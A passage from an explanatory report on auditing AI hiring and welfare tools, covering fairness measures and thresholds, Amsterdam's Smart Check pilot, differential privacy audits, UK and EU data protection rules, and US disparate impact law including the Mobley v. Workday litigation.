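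This matters most for small groups. Analysts shortlisted 3.5% of the 285 entries for non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9% for men, a ratio of 0.295. If all 285 entries were independent, the ratio's 95% interval would be about 0.16 to 0.54. But the entries may represent far fewer than 285 people, and Galdón-Clavell calls the finding indicative, not conclusive.

Galdón-Clavell also reports that 24% of records have no gender recorded, more than the 20% in the example of the 500 applicants. It is unclear which records the 24% refers to, because the stated totals of more than 240,000 entries each for men and women account for nearly all of the data.

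An impact ratio can't reveal that a group is missing altogether. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but were absent from the agency's data, so they had no selection rate to compare. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by checking the candidate pool against official labour statistics. The agency might have failed to reach older people or screened them out, or somebody might have removed their records from the dataset.

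The gender gap in shortlisting also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates roughly halved over the same period, which would have cut the gap to about 3.3 points if the ratio between women's and men's rates had stayed the same. Women's relative position therefore seems to have improved, but the data can't show why. An auditor who looked only at 2017 would have reached a very different conclusion from one who looked only at 2022.

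### Thresholds borrowed from elsewhere

A regulator might hope to avoid some of these judgements by setting one numerical limit for every audit. Jafta and colleagues tested this idea for decisions, such as lending, about people in different neighbourhoods. They used simulated cities because nobody knows for certain whether a real system is fair. Each main simulation had 800 residents, with the protected group concentrated in certain areas. The researchers made the decisions fair in some cities and unfair in others, then audited about 500 cities of each kind.

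Their measure counts the pairs of people with similar merit in which the person from the area with more members of the protected group gets the worse result. It gives more weight to closer matches and to larger differences between areas. Some such pairs occur by chance, so even a fair system scores above zero. Its score depends on the city, because results can cluster geographically for legitimate reasons, such as local labour markets, and these clusters sometimes happen to coincide with where the protected group lives.

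Jafta and colleagues set a threshold that only 5% of fair cities without clustering would exceed, and applied it to fair cities with clustering. This wrongly flagged 21.0% of them when the auditor knew the true neighbourhood patterns and each person's true merit, and 9.2% when the auditor had to estimate both, as in a real audit. When they calculated a separate threshold for each city, the false alarm rates fell to 6.2% and 3.4%, but the audit using estimates detected only 22.4% of unfair cities, down from 27.4%.

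Jafta and colleagues chose two of the simulated cities to illustrate how a single threshold can be wrong in both directions.

| | City A (fair) | City B (unfair) |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 (flagged) | 0.0441 (not flagged) |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 (not flagged) | 0.0396 (flagged) |

Even with a larger sample of 1,600 residents per city, the borrowed threshold wrongly flagged 17.8% of fair cities in the version where the auditor knew the true patterns.

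Setting a threshold for each city also requires judgement, because someone has to specify how much geographical variation a fair system may show. In the version with known patterns, an audit that allowed only broad regional variation detected 46.6% of unfair cities. One that allowed much finer variation detected 14.6%, because it treated much of the unfairness as legitimate variation. Jafta and colleagues want the regulator to fix this choice before anyone sees the outcomes, so that nobody can adjust it to get a preferred verdict.

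These error rates apply to one geographical measure in artificial cities, and they don't show how often the four-fifths threshold misleads. But the realistic audit missed almost four in five unfair cities at the level of unfairness studied, so Jafta and colleagues say that an audit's failure to flag a system is weak evidence that the system is fair.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Smart Check, the Amsterdam welfare model that had poor accuracy in a live pilot, also went through unusually thorough fairness tests. It scored welfare applications using 15 characteristics, which did not include nationality, gender or age. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the first version of the model and calculated four measures from them.

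| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model's results were worse for non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and worse for Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants in these data were "investigation worthy", so some disparity was unavoidable. Those labels came from earlier decisions by city staff, and the city admitted that labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect how staff judged the applicants.

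The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. Before launch, it ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. It also tested the existing process, in which caseworkers decided whom to investigate. To correct the first model, the city reweighted past cases in the training data according to whether the person had a Western nationality.

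| Process tested | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| First model, before launch | Non-Dutch nationals (by 30%) and men (by 14%) |
| Reweighted model, before launch | Little difference by nationality |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch nationals and women (by 22%) |

The correction had worked on the old applications, but in the live pilot the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications in the pilot, few enough that chance may explain part of the reversal. Lighthouse Reports found that the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, but gives no margin of error. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, the 95% interval would run from 8% fewer wrongful flags for women to 61% more. Whatever the cause, the test before launch showed only how the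 model treated one earlier set of applications.

Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also increased the disparity between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested for. The mathematics rules out equality on every measure at once, but a more accurate model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it says that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

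Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes, worse off. The figures the city released to Lighthouse Reports cover single characteristics such as gender and citizenship, so they can't show whether this happened. The city ran the calculations itself to protect applicants' data, and could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

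*Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register, lists the model as out of use. It still includes the statement that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, which was a finding from tests before launch. The project's manager told reporters that after the pilot the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The city stopped the pilot and went back to using caseworkers, who in its own tests had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

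## Privacy: what leakage tests can and cannot show

The term "privacy audit" covers two kinds of work. One tests whether a model reveals its training data. The other examines whether an organisation handles personal data properly, for example by deleting old job applications on time. A vendor can do well on one and badly on the other, because even if it deletes the applications on time, a model trained on them may still reveal who applied.

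### Membership inference

Suppose the vendor trained version 4 of the hiring tool on 10,000 past applications. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular person's record was among them. Models usually fit their training records better than new ones, so a simple attack measures the model's error on the record and classifies it as a training record if the error is below a threshold.

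A correct guess can reveal something sensitive, such as that someone was looking for another job. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) also cites research showing that attackers can sometimes infer sensitive attributes or reconstruct whole training records.

An attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that it flags as training data. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other records that it flags. Suppose the rates are 30% and 1%. If half of the records tested were in the training data, the attack classifies only 64.5% of all records correctly, but about 97% of the records it flags were in the training data. The people it flags therefore have little privacy left about whether their records were used.

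### Differential privacy and the audit bound

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what an algorithm produces. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

If ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference. If ε is 1, the record can make an outcome at most e (about 2.7) times as likely, plus the small allowance δ. The usual method for training a model under such a limit, DP-SGD, caps each record's influence on every training step and adds random noise.

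The definition also limits every membership attack. Let D include the person's record and D′ leave it out, and let S be all the outputs for which the attack guesses "in". The probability on the left is then the TPR and the one on the right is the FPR, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Subtracting δ, dividing by the FPR and taking logarithms gives the audit bound:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

For the attack above, with δ = 0, this is ln(0.30 / 0.01) = 3.4. The result would refute a claim by the vendor that ε = 1, because at ε = 1 no attack with a 1% FPR can have a TPR above 2.7%.

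These rates are estimates, so the auditor has to allow for chance. The direct method is to train many models with a test record, called a canary, and many without it. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 of each, and the attack guesses "in" for 300 of the models with the canary and 10 of those without it. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) replaces the TPR with its lower confidence limit and the FPR with its upper one. At 95% confidence overall, these limits are 27.2% and 1.8%, so ε is at least 2.7. With 100 models of each kind and the same rates, the bound falls to 1.4.

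### Auditing with one training run

Few auditors can afford to train 2,000 copies of a large model. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) describes an audit that needs only one. The auditor prepares many canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores every canary, guesses that those with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest were not, and can abstain on the rest.

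Before seeing the model, the auditor has a 50% chance of guessing any coin flip correctly. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, seeing the model can raise the odds from 1 to at most 2.7, or a 73% chance. An auditor who guesses 90 of 100 canaries correctly can therefore reject the claim that ε is 1.

All the guesses depend on the same model, which complicates the statistics. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), an auditing toolkit, notes that such attacks break the independence assumption behind one of its methods for calculating confidence intervals. According to *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025), Steinke and colleagues were the first to derive a rigorous bound from one run, but their bound can be far below the true ε even for a simple algorithm that adds bell-shaped noise. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) shows that auditors can close this gap for a general class of privacy guarantees. In *Let's Ask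 Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) get higher bounds for DP-SGD by keeping the canaries' numerical scores instead of reducing them to yes-or-no guesses, though their method needs white-box access.

A higher bound is an improvement only if it is valid. Dorseuil and colleagues found that many published audits try several thresholds for guessing that a record was in the training data, then report whichever gives the highest bound without correcting for the choice. This favours thresholds that look better than they are by chance. When they re-analysed earlier audits, the reported bounds exceeded the theoretical limit up to four times as often as the stated confidence allowed, which would be up to 20% of the time at a nominal error rate of 5%. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% lower.

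An auditor who uses the same data to choose the threshold and calculate the bound can wrongly accuse a vendor of breaking a privacy guarantee. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the data and calculate the bound on the rest. The same problem arises in one-run audits when the auditor chooses the number of guesses after seeing the results.

### Why a weak attack does not show that a model is private

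Suppose another attack on the hiring tool has a TPR of 2% and an FPR of 1%. This gives a lower bound on ε of ln 2 ≈ 0.7, which is consistent with the vendor's claim of ε = 1 but equally consistent with ε = 10. The bound could be low because the model reveals very little or because the auditor used a poor attack.

A stronger attack can change an audit's result. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) tested image classifiers trained with DP-SGD. In some settings, a stronger attack raised the lower bound on privacy loss to as much as three times the original one-run method's figure, although the guarantee under test was the same. An auditor using only the weaker attack would have reported a much more reassuring figure.

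*UniAud* (2025) points out that the amount of data also limits the bound an audit can report, even if every guess is correct. With 300 models trained with the canary, 300 without it and no wrong guesses, the 95% bound on ε is about 4.4. An algorithm that published its training data in full would get the same result, even though it satisfies no finite ε.

An upper limit on ε has to come from a mathematical proof about the algorithm. Such a proof covers every possible attack, including those not yet invented. For DP-SGD, the proof relates ε to the amount of noise, the cap on each record's influence and the number of training steps. The proof applies to the vendor's model only if the vendor's code does what the proof assumes.

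Code meant to provide differential privacy often fails to do so. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 violations that affected their guarantees. The method requires access to the code. The auditor runs the program on one dataset and records what each noise-adding step produces, then runs it on a dataset that differs by one record while forcing those steps to produce the same results. Any value that is supposed to depend only on those results should be the same in both runs. If one differs, private data has leaked into it. The auditor also checks whether the inputs to each noise-adding step differ by more than the program assumed when it set the amount of noise.

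Unlike a membership attack, this check shows where the fault is. But it can reveal only faults that affect the datasets the auditor tries, so a clean result supports the guarantee but doesn't prove it. A cryptographic proof can show that the vendor ran the stated algorithm, but Cebere and colleagues note that it doesn't establish that the algorithm has the claimed privacy guarantee.

The guarantee must also cover the right unit. If δ is 0 and ε limits the effect of one application, the limit for a woman who applied three times is 3ε. *Canaries in the Bank* audits a guarantee for each user, which covers all of that person's records together.

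Even a correct guarantee may offer little protection if ε is large. At ε = 8 and δ = 0, the limit allows an attack to identify more than 99.9% of training records while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of other records. An auditor could therefore confirm a vendor's claim of ε = 8 without showing that applicants are well protected.

### Data protection audits

An audit of how an organisation handles personal data uses different evidence. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that the auditors read policies, interviewed technical and compliance staff, and examined design documents and system specifications. They looked at what personal data each provider collected, where it came from, where it went, how long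 the provider kept it and who could access it. They also reviewed data protection impact assessments, in which an organisation examines the risks to people before it starts using their data.

Comparing documents with practice exposed problems that a leakage test would miss. One provider promised in its privacy notice to keep candidates' profiles for one year, but restarted the year whenever it added new information, so it kept most of its database indefinitely. Another had not reviewed its impact assessments since 2019, despite several significant changes to its tool. Some providers logged who viewed or edited personal data but did not meaningfully review the logs, so inappropriate access could have gone unnoticed.

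The ICO made 296 recommendations. According to its executive summary, providers accepted all of them, but the detailed figures are 97% accepted and 3% partially accepted. Accepting a recommendation commits a provider to act but does not show that it has fixed the problem. The ICO followed up with organisations that had significant outstanding risks and confirmed that they had worked towards making the changes.

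The ICO calls its findings a "snapshot in time". Providers took part voluntarily, so the audits can't show how common each problem is across the industry. The audits also excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data. Reading documents and interviewing staff can't establish how much a trained model reveals about individual applicants, so the auditor would have to test the model.

Auditing providers also gives limited evidence about how employers use their tools. The tools in the 2024 audits were designed to support human recruiters, not to decide alone. The ICO later spoke to more than 30 employers. Its *Recruitment rewired* (2026) reported that many of those using automation were likely relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. It describes this work as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation", so the finding carries less assurance than an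 audit would. It still gives auditors good reason to check how recruiters use a tool as well as what the provider intended.

### Fairness tests need sensitive data

A vendor that collects as little personal data as possible may be unable to test its tool for discrimination. An auditor needs to know applicants' ethnicity to calculate impact ratios by ethnicity. European and UK data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, health and religion, but not sex or age.

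Several providers in the ICO audits inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names, instead of asking them. These providers could estimate ethnicity only in broad groups such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and could not infer characteristics such as disability. The ICO concluded that inferred data is not accurate enough to monitor bias effectively, and that it still counts as special category data, so the privacy rules still applied.

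Wrong guesses also tend to make disparities look smaller. Suppose the hiring tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 380 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.76. If the vendor infers sex from names and gets 10% of each group wrong at random, it labels 900 women and 100 men as women, of whom 342 + 50 = 392 advance. It labels 900 men and 100 women as men, of whom 450 + 38 = 488 advance. The measured ratio is 0.803, so the tool appears to meet the four-fifths criterion when it does not.

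The ICO suggests asking candidates directly in an optional survey after the recruitment process. This gives more accurate data, but some people will leave the survey blank, so group data will be missing for them.

The EU has created an explicit exception that lets organisations use special category data for bias testing. The AI Act originally gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems, under Article 10(5). The Digital Omnibus on AI replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers, such as the employer in the hiring example, and to other AI systems and models. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026. Article 4a belongs to a chapter of the Act that already applies, so organisations can rely on it now, although the main duties for high-risk hiring tools start in December 2027.

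The permission is narrow. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, which matches what the EU's data protection bodies had recommended in a joint opinion in January 2026, as summarised by the National Law Review. The organisation must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, including by replacing names with codes.
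- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the organisation documents that access.
- Other parties do not receive or access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

An employer testing selection rates has a good argument on the first condition. Tests with invented applicants can show how a tool responds to a change in ethnicity, but not how many real applicants of each ethnicity it rejected. One provider in the ICO audits relied on an outside firm that tested for adverse impact using only artificial data, so those tests could not show the tool's rejection rates for real applicants.

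The ban on access by other parties is harder to reconcile with an independent audit because, read literally, it could prevent an outside auditor from seeing individual applicants' ethnicity. The employer might then have to run the calculations itself, leaving the auditor to verify the procedure and the totals. The deletion rule also limits later checks, because nobody can recalculate an impact ratio once the data has been deleted. An employer that wants its result to remain checkable should have the auditor verify it before the deletion date, and should keep the totals and the code.

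Article 4a permits bias testing but expressly does not require it of deployers or for systems outside the high-risk category. The rest of data protection law still applies, including the requirements of lawful basis and proportionality.

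## Lawfulness: why a measurement is not a legal conclusion

An auditor with reliable data on applicants' sex can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio, but cannot tell from the ratio whether the employer has broken the law. A court also considers why the employer uses the tool and what the employer could have used instead.

### The three steps of a disparate impact case

US employment law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional, while disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that appears neutral. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test for its better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The lower courts had found no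 intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well.

In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, describes three steps in a case that reaches summary judgment or trial.

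| Step | Who must prove it | What an audit can supply | What the court must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular practice causes a disparate impact | Claimant | Selection rates, margins of error and tests of the tool on its own | Which practice and which applicants to examine, and whether the gap is big enough |
| The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | Employer | Evidence of how well scores predict an outcome | Whether that outcome represents the job, and how strong the need must be |
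| The employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative | Claimant | Comparisons with other models or cut-offs | Whether the alternative serves the employer's purpose equally well and is realistically available |

The first step requires proof of causation. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the cannery jobs went mostly to nonwhite workers and the other jobs mostly to white workers. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the workers had to identify the specific practice that produced the gap. The log of 2,000 outcomes is better evidence because it links the gap to one tool and one cut-off.

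A log that stores only final results would be less useful, because a claimant can challenge a single step of the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The employer then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence against a claim by people who had failed the test. In the earlier example, where recruiters added 40 women to the tool's recommendations, the employer could face a claim about the tool's ratio of 0.76 despite the final ratio of 0.84. Title VII also lets a claimant challenge the whole process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis.

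At the second step, the employer could use the accuracy results from the earlier example. In that example, 80% of the tool's hires did well, compared with 50% of the applicants who were hired at random from those the tool had rejected. These figures suggest that the score predicts managers' ratings, but a court may doubt the ratings. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court criticised a study that compared test scores with supervisors' rankings, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging.

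The third step also depends on outcomes that nobody has observed. Suppose the claimant's expert finds that the ratio would rise from 0.84 to 0.95 if the tool gave stockroom experience the same weight as warehouse experience. The revised tool would advance some people whom version 4 rejected, and the employer has no performance records for them. So although the expert can calculate the new ratio exactly, they can only estimate whether the revised tool would choose equally good workers.

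### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines say that a gap too small to breach the rule may still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and that a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers. The rule therefore helps agencies with the first of the three steps but does not address the other two.

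Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise computer scientists who treat the two as equivalent. They argue that researchers took one number out of a legal process, built it into software for measuring fairness and named the result after the legal doctrine. Some then applied it to areas such as lending, which the guidelines containing the rule never covered. A program that labels a ratio of 0.84 "no disparate impact" omits most of the legal analysis.

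Courts often ask whether chance could explain a gap, and commonly treat a gap of more than about two standard deviations as significant. In the hiring example, the gap between 50% and 42% is 3.6 standard deviations. If the tool selected men and women at the same rate in the long run, a gap this large would occur about once in 3,000 samples. The tool passes the four-fifths rule, but a claimant could still use the gap to establish the first step. If 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women advance, the ratio of 0.70 fails the rule, but the gap is just under one standard deviation.

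The Boston police force's drug tests show how far the two measures can diverge. Over eight years, about 1.3% of Black officers and cadets tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of white ones. The ratio of the two groups' pass rates was about 0.99, even though Black officers failed more than four times as often. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court accepted the statistically significant gap as proof of disparate impact and declined to require a breach of the four-fifths rule. It left business necessity and alternatives for later.

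At a very large employer, even a gap that affects few people can be statistically significant. Some courts therefore also consider practical significance, but there is no agreed threshold for it. The law firm Ogletree describes adverse-impact analysis as a statistical method, not a separate legal theory. Claimants can also use data to help prove intentional discrimination, so a report an employer commissioned for one purpose may become evidence for another.

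### Estimating whether a less discriminatory model exists

A claimant who reaches the third step may have to show that a better version of a large commercial model is possible, despite having neither the money to train one nor the right to inspect the original. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes training small models and using them to predict what a large one could achieve.

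Their method measures performance by loss, a penalty that is largest when a model is confident and wrong. It measures disparity by the gap Δ between two groups' average scores. Each gap has a lowest achievable loss, and these pairs of gap and loss form a curve called the Pareto frontier. If the contested model lies above the curve, a model with the same loss and a smaller gap should exist.

Cen and colleagues derive an upper bound on this curve, which they use as an estimate of it. In simplified form, it is

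lowest loss at gap Δ ≈ a + b × (1/N^α + 1/D^β) + h(Δ)

N is the number of parameters in the model, D is the number of training examples, and h gives the shape of the curve. The size terms do not depend on Δ, so making the model larger lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The claimant can therefore learn the shape from small models.

The claimant first trains several small models with different penalties for disparity, plots each one's loss against its gap, and fits the formula to the best points. The formula has seven unknown constants, including three in h, so seven good small models could be enough. The claimant then puts the contested model's size and amount of training data into the formula to get a predicted curve. If the contested model has a gap of 0.08 and the curve reaches the same loss at a gap of 0.05, the method predicts that an alternative exists with a gap 0.03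 smaller.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records with 20 features and two groups. They compared models of different sizes across 100 penalty settings, with three training runs for each setting. A single set of constants predicted the curves for the different sizes closely, though not perfectly, even though the records violated the proof's assumption that a person's group is unrelated to their other features. The experiment varied model size but not the amount of training data, and it did not include a real hiring tool.

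The paper describes the method as conservative, because the small models a claimant finds may not be the best possible and the formula is an upper bound. But the choice of curve can introduce an error in the other direction. Many sets of constants fitted the same points, and the paper suggests that a claimant might choose a curve lying entirely below them. A lower curve makes the contested model look further from the frontier, so the employer could object that the alternative exists only because of how the expert fitted the curve.

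Some models on the curve might also be unlawful to use. The paper's definitions allow a model to take a person's group as an input, while Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex. A claimant would probably have to exclude models that do this. The gap in average scores also differs from the gap that matters to applicants, which is the gap in selection rates after a cut-off.

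The claimant still needs a small sample of the training and test data, plus estimates of N and D, and the developer holds most of this information. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how courts would treat the evidence. If a judge did not accept it as proof of an alternative, the claimant could still use it to support a request for more access.

### Bias tests as evidence in Mobley v. Workday

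The leading US case on AI hiring tools has so far largely concerned who may sue and what evidence they can obtain. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to employers. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), Mobley alleges that he sent more than 100 applications to companies using the tools and that all were rejected, some within hours. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed.

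In June 2026, Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software penalises "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday responded that its tools consider only job qualifications and that it tests them rigorously to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. Considering only job qualifications does not rebut a disparate impact claim, because a tool can disadvantage a group without using the protected trait. Workday's testing could be relevant, but the plaintiffs cannot check it.

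The plaintiffs had asked for the data, code and results from Workday's bias tests. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused in May 2026, ruling that attorney-client privilege protected all three. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and that the company had run the tests to obtain legal advice and had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived the privilege by mentioning its tests in a public "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside the litigation was not enough to waive it, and Lin upheld the order in June.

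Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter for defence lawyers, warns that a company may lose the privilege if it uses favourable test results to defend itself in court. It advises companies to keep tests for legal advice separate from those for regulatory compliance. A company that follows this advice could publish a good compliance audit while keeping worse results confidential, so a favourable public report does not show that every test was favourable.

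Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. She did order Workday to produce the workforce reports it files with federal agencies, because it uses the same AI tools for its own hiring. These reports include counts of employees by job category, race and sex. Nobody can calculate a selection rate from these counts without knowing how many people in each group applied.

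The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes. Workday opposed this in November and asked Lin to break up a separate age discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that its customers switch on and configure three different features, that there is no evidence these features scored most members of the age group, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery did not include it.

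These are arguments, not findings, but they show how missing records can weaken a claim, whether or not the tool is biased. For example, if the logs don't record which features the tool used to score an applicant, causation is hard to prove.

Workday also points to the plaintiffs' declarations, which describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features have no effect. People who were hired have little reason to join such a case, so the plaintiffs would probably report rejections from both kinds of employer even if the features had an effect. A better test would compare selection rates by age, for all applicants to similar jobs, with and without the features.

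The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. Lin will then consider whether the applicants can sue together, a separate question from whether the software unlawfully discriminated. In July 2026, she refused to let Workday appeal early against the ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

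### Anti-bias testing under state law

California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims and defences. A court can consider the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the tests, their results, and the employer's response to them. A recent test on the employer's own applicants, followed by a change to the cut-off, should therefore count for more than an old test by the vendor. The regulations also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

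An employer cannot easily benefit from both this rule and the privilege that protected Workday's tests, because it cannot keep its results confidential and also offer them as evidence of careful testing. Houston Harbaugh adds that regulations encouraging routine audits will help plaintiffs argue that a company tested for business reasons, which would weaken its claim of privilege.

Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that, since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited AI use that has the effect of discriminating in employment. The state also bans using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups. Under Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim, but courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. Neither the California nor the Connecticut provision makes a favourable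 test a complete defence.

Large outside studies can also prompt legal scrutiny. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than four million applications to 150 employers that used a leading hiring platform. The researchers estimated that about 40,000 more applications from qualified Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if the system had recommended all racial groups at equal rates. The total shows the scale of the disparity, but a claimant suing one employer would need evidence about that employer's jobs and applicants. The employer could still try to justify using the tool.

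### Federal policy since 2025

The federal government has moved away from disparate impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to give such claims low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, had earlier supported Mobley's case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the EEOC later deleted the guidance on AI and adverse impact it had cited in that case.

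The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, dated 9 June 2026, concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. It argues that liability for unequal results, regardless of likely intent, pushes employers to make decisions by race. On its reading, disparate impact is a way to detect hidden intentional discrimination. It proposes three changes to how courts and agencies apply the test:

- Courts should presume that selection procedures are job-related, and an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.
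- Claimants should prove that the practice itself, and not outside factors or other practices, caused the disparity.
- Claimants should produce specific evidence of an available alternative that is equally effective and has less disparate impact.

The hiring tool's impact ratio would be the same under either reading of the law, but whether the tool is lawful could depend on which reading applies. Suppose its scores correlate only weakly with managers' ratings. The employer might lose at the second step under a demanding view of business necessity, but would probably pass under the Office's view. If women are selected less often only because they have less warehouse experience, the employer might also call that an outside factor. Yet in *Griggs*, too, the difference in schooling arose outside the company.

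According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of equal employment agencies have responded that the Supreme Court has enforced Title VII's rules on disparate treatment and disparate impact together for many years without finding a constitutional conflict. They also criticise the opinion's reliance on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Another law firm, Hinckley Allen, notes that the opinion is not binding but indicates how federal agencies may act.

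The EEOC is also withdrawing its own guidance. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent a proposal to rescind its decades-old guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the federal agenda projected final action on the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. According to the EEOC's summary, the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply them. In October, the commission also voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

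Rescinding the guidelines would remove the EEOC's endorsement of the four-fifths rule but leave the law's three steps in place. Only Congress can change the statute, and applicants can still sue privately, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case are doing. A vendor would be wrong to tell customers in December 2026 that impact ratios no longer matter, or that a ratio above 0.8 makes its tool lawful.

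### Indirect discrimination in EU law

The closest EU equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the EU directive on sex discrimination at work, it occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies the practice and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary. The words "would put" allow a claimant to challenge a practice before there are statistics on its effects.

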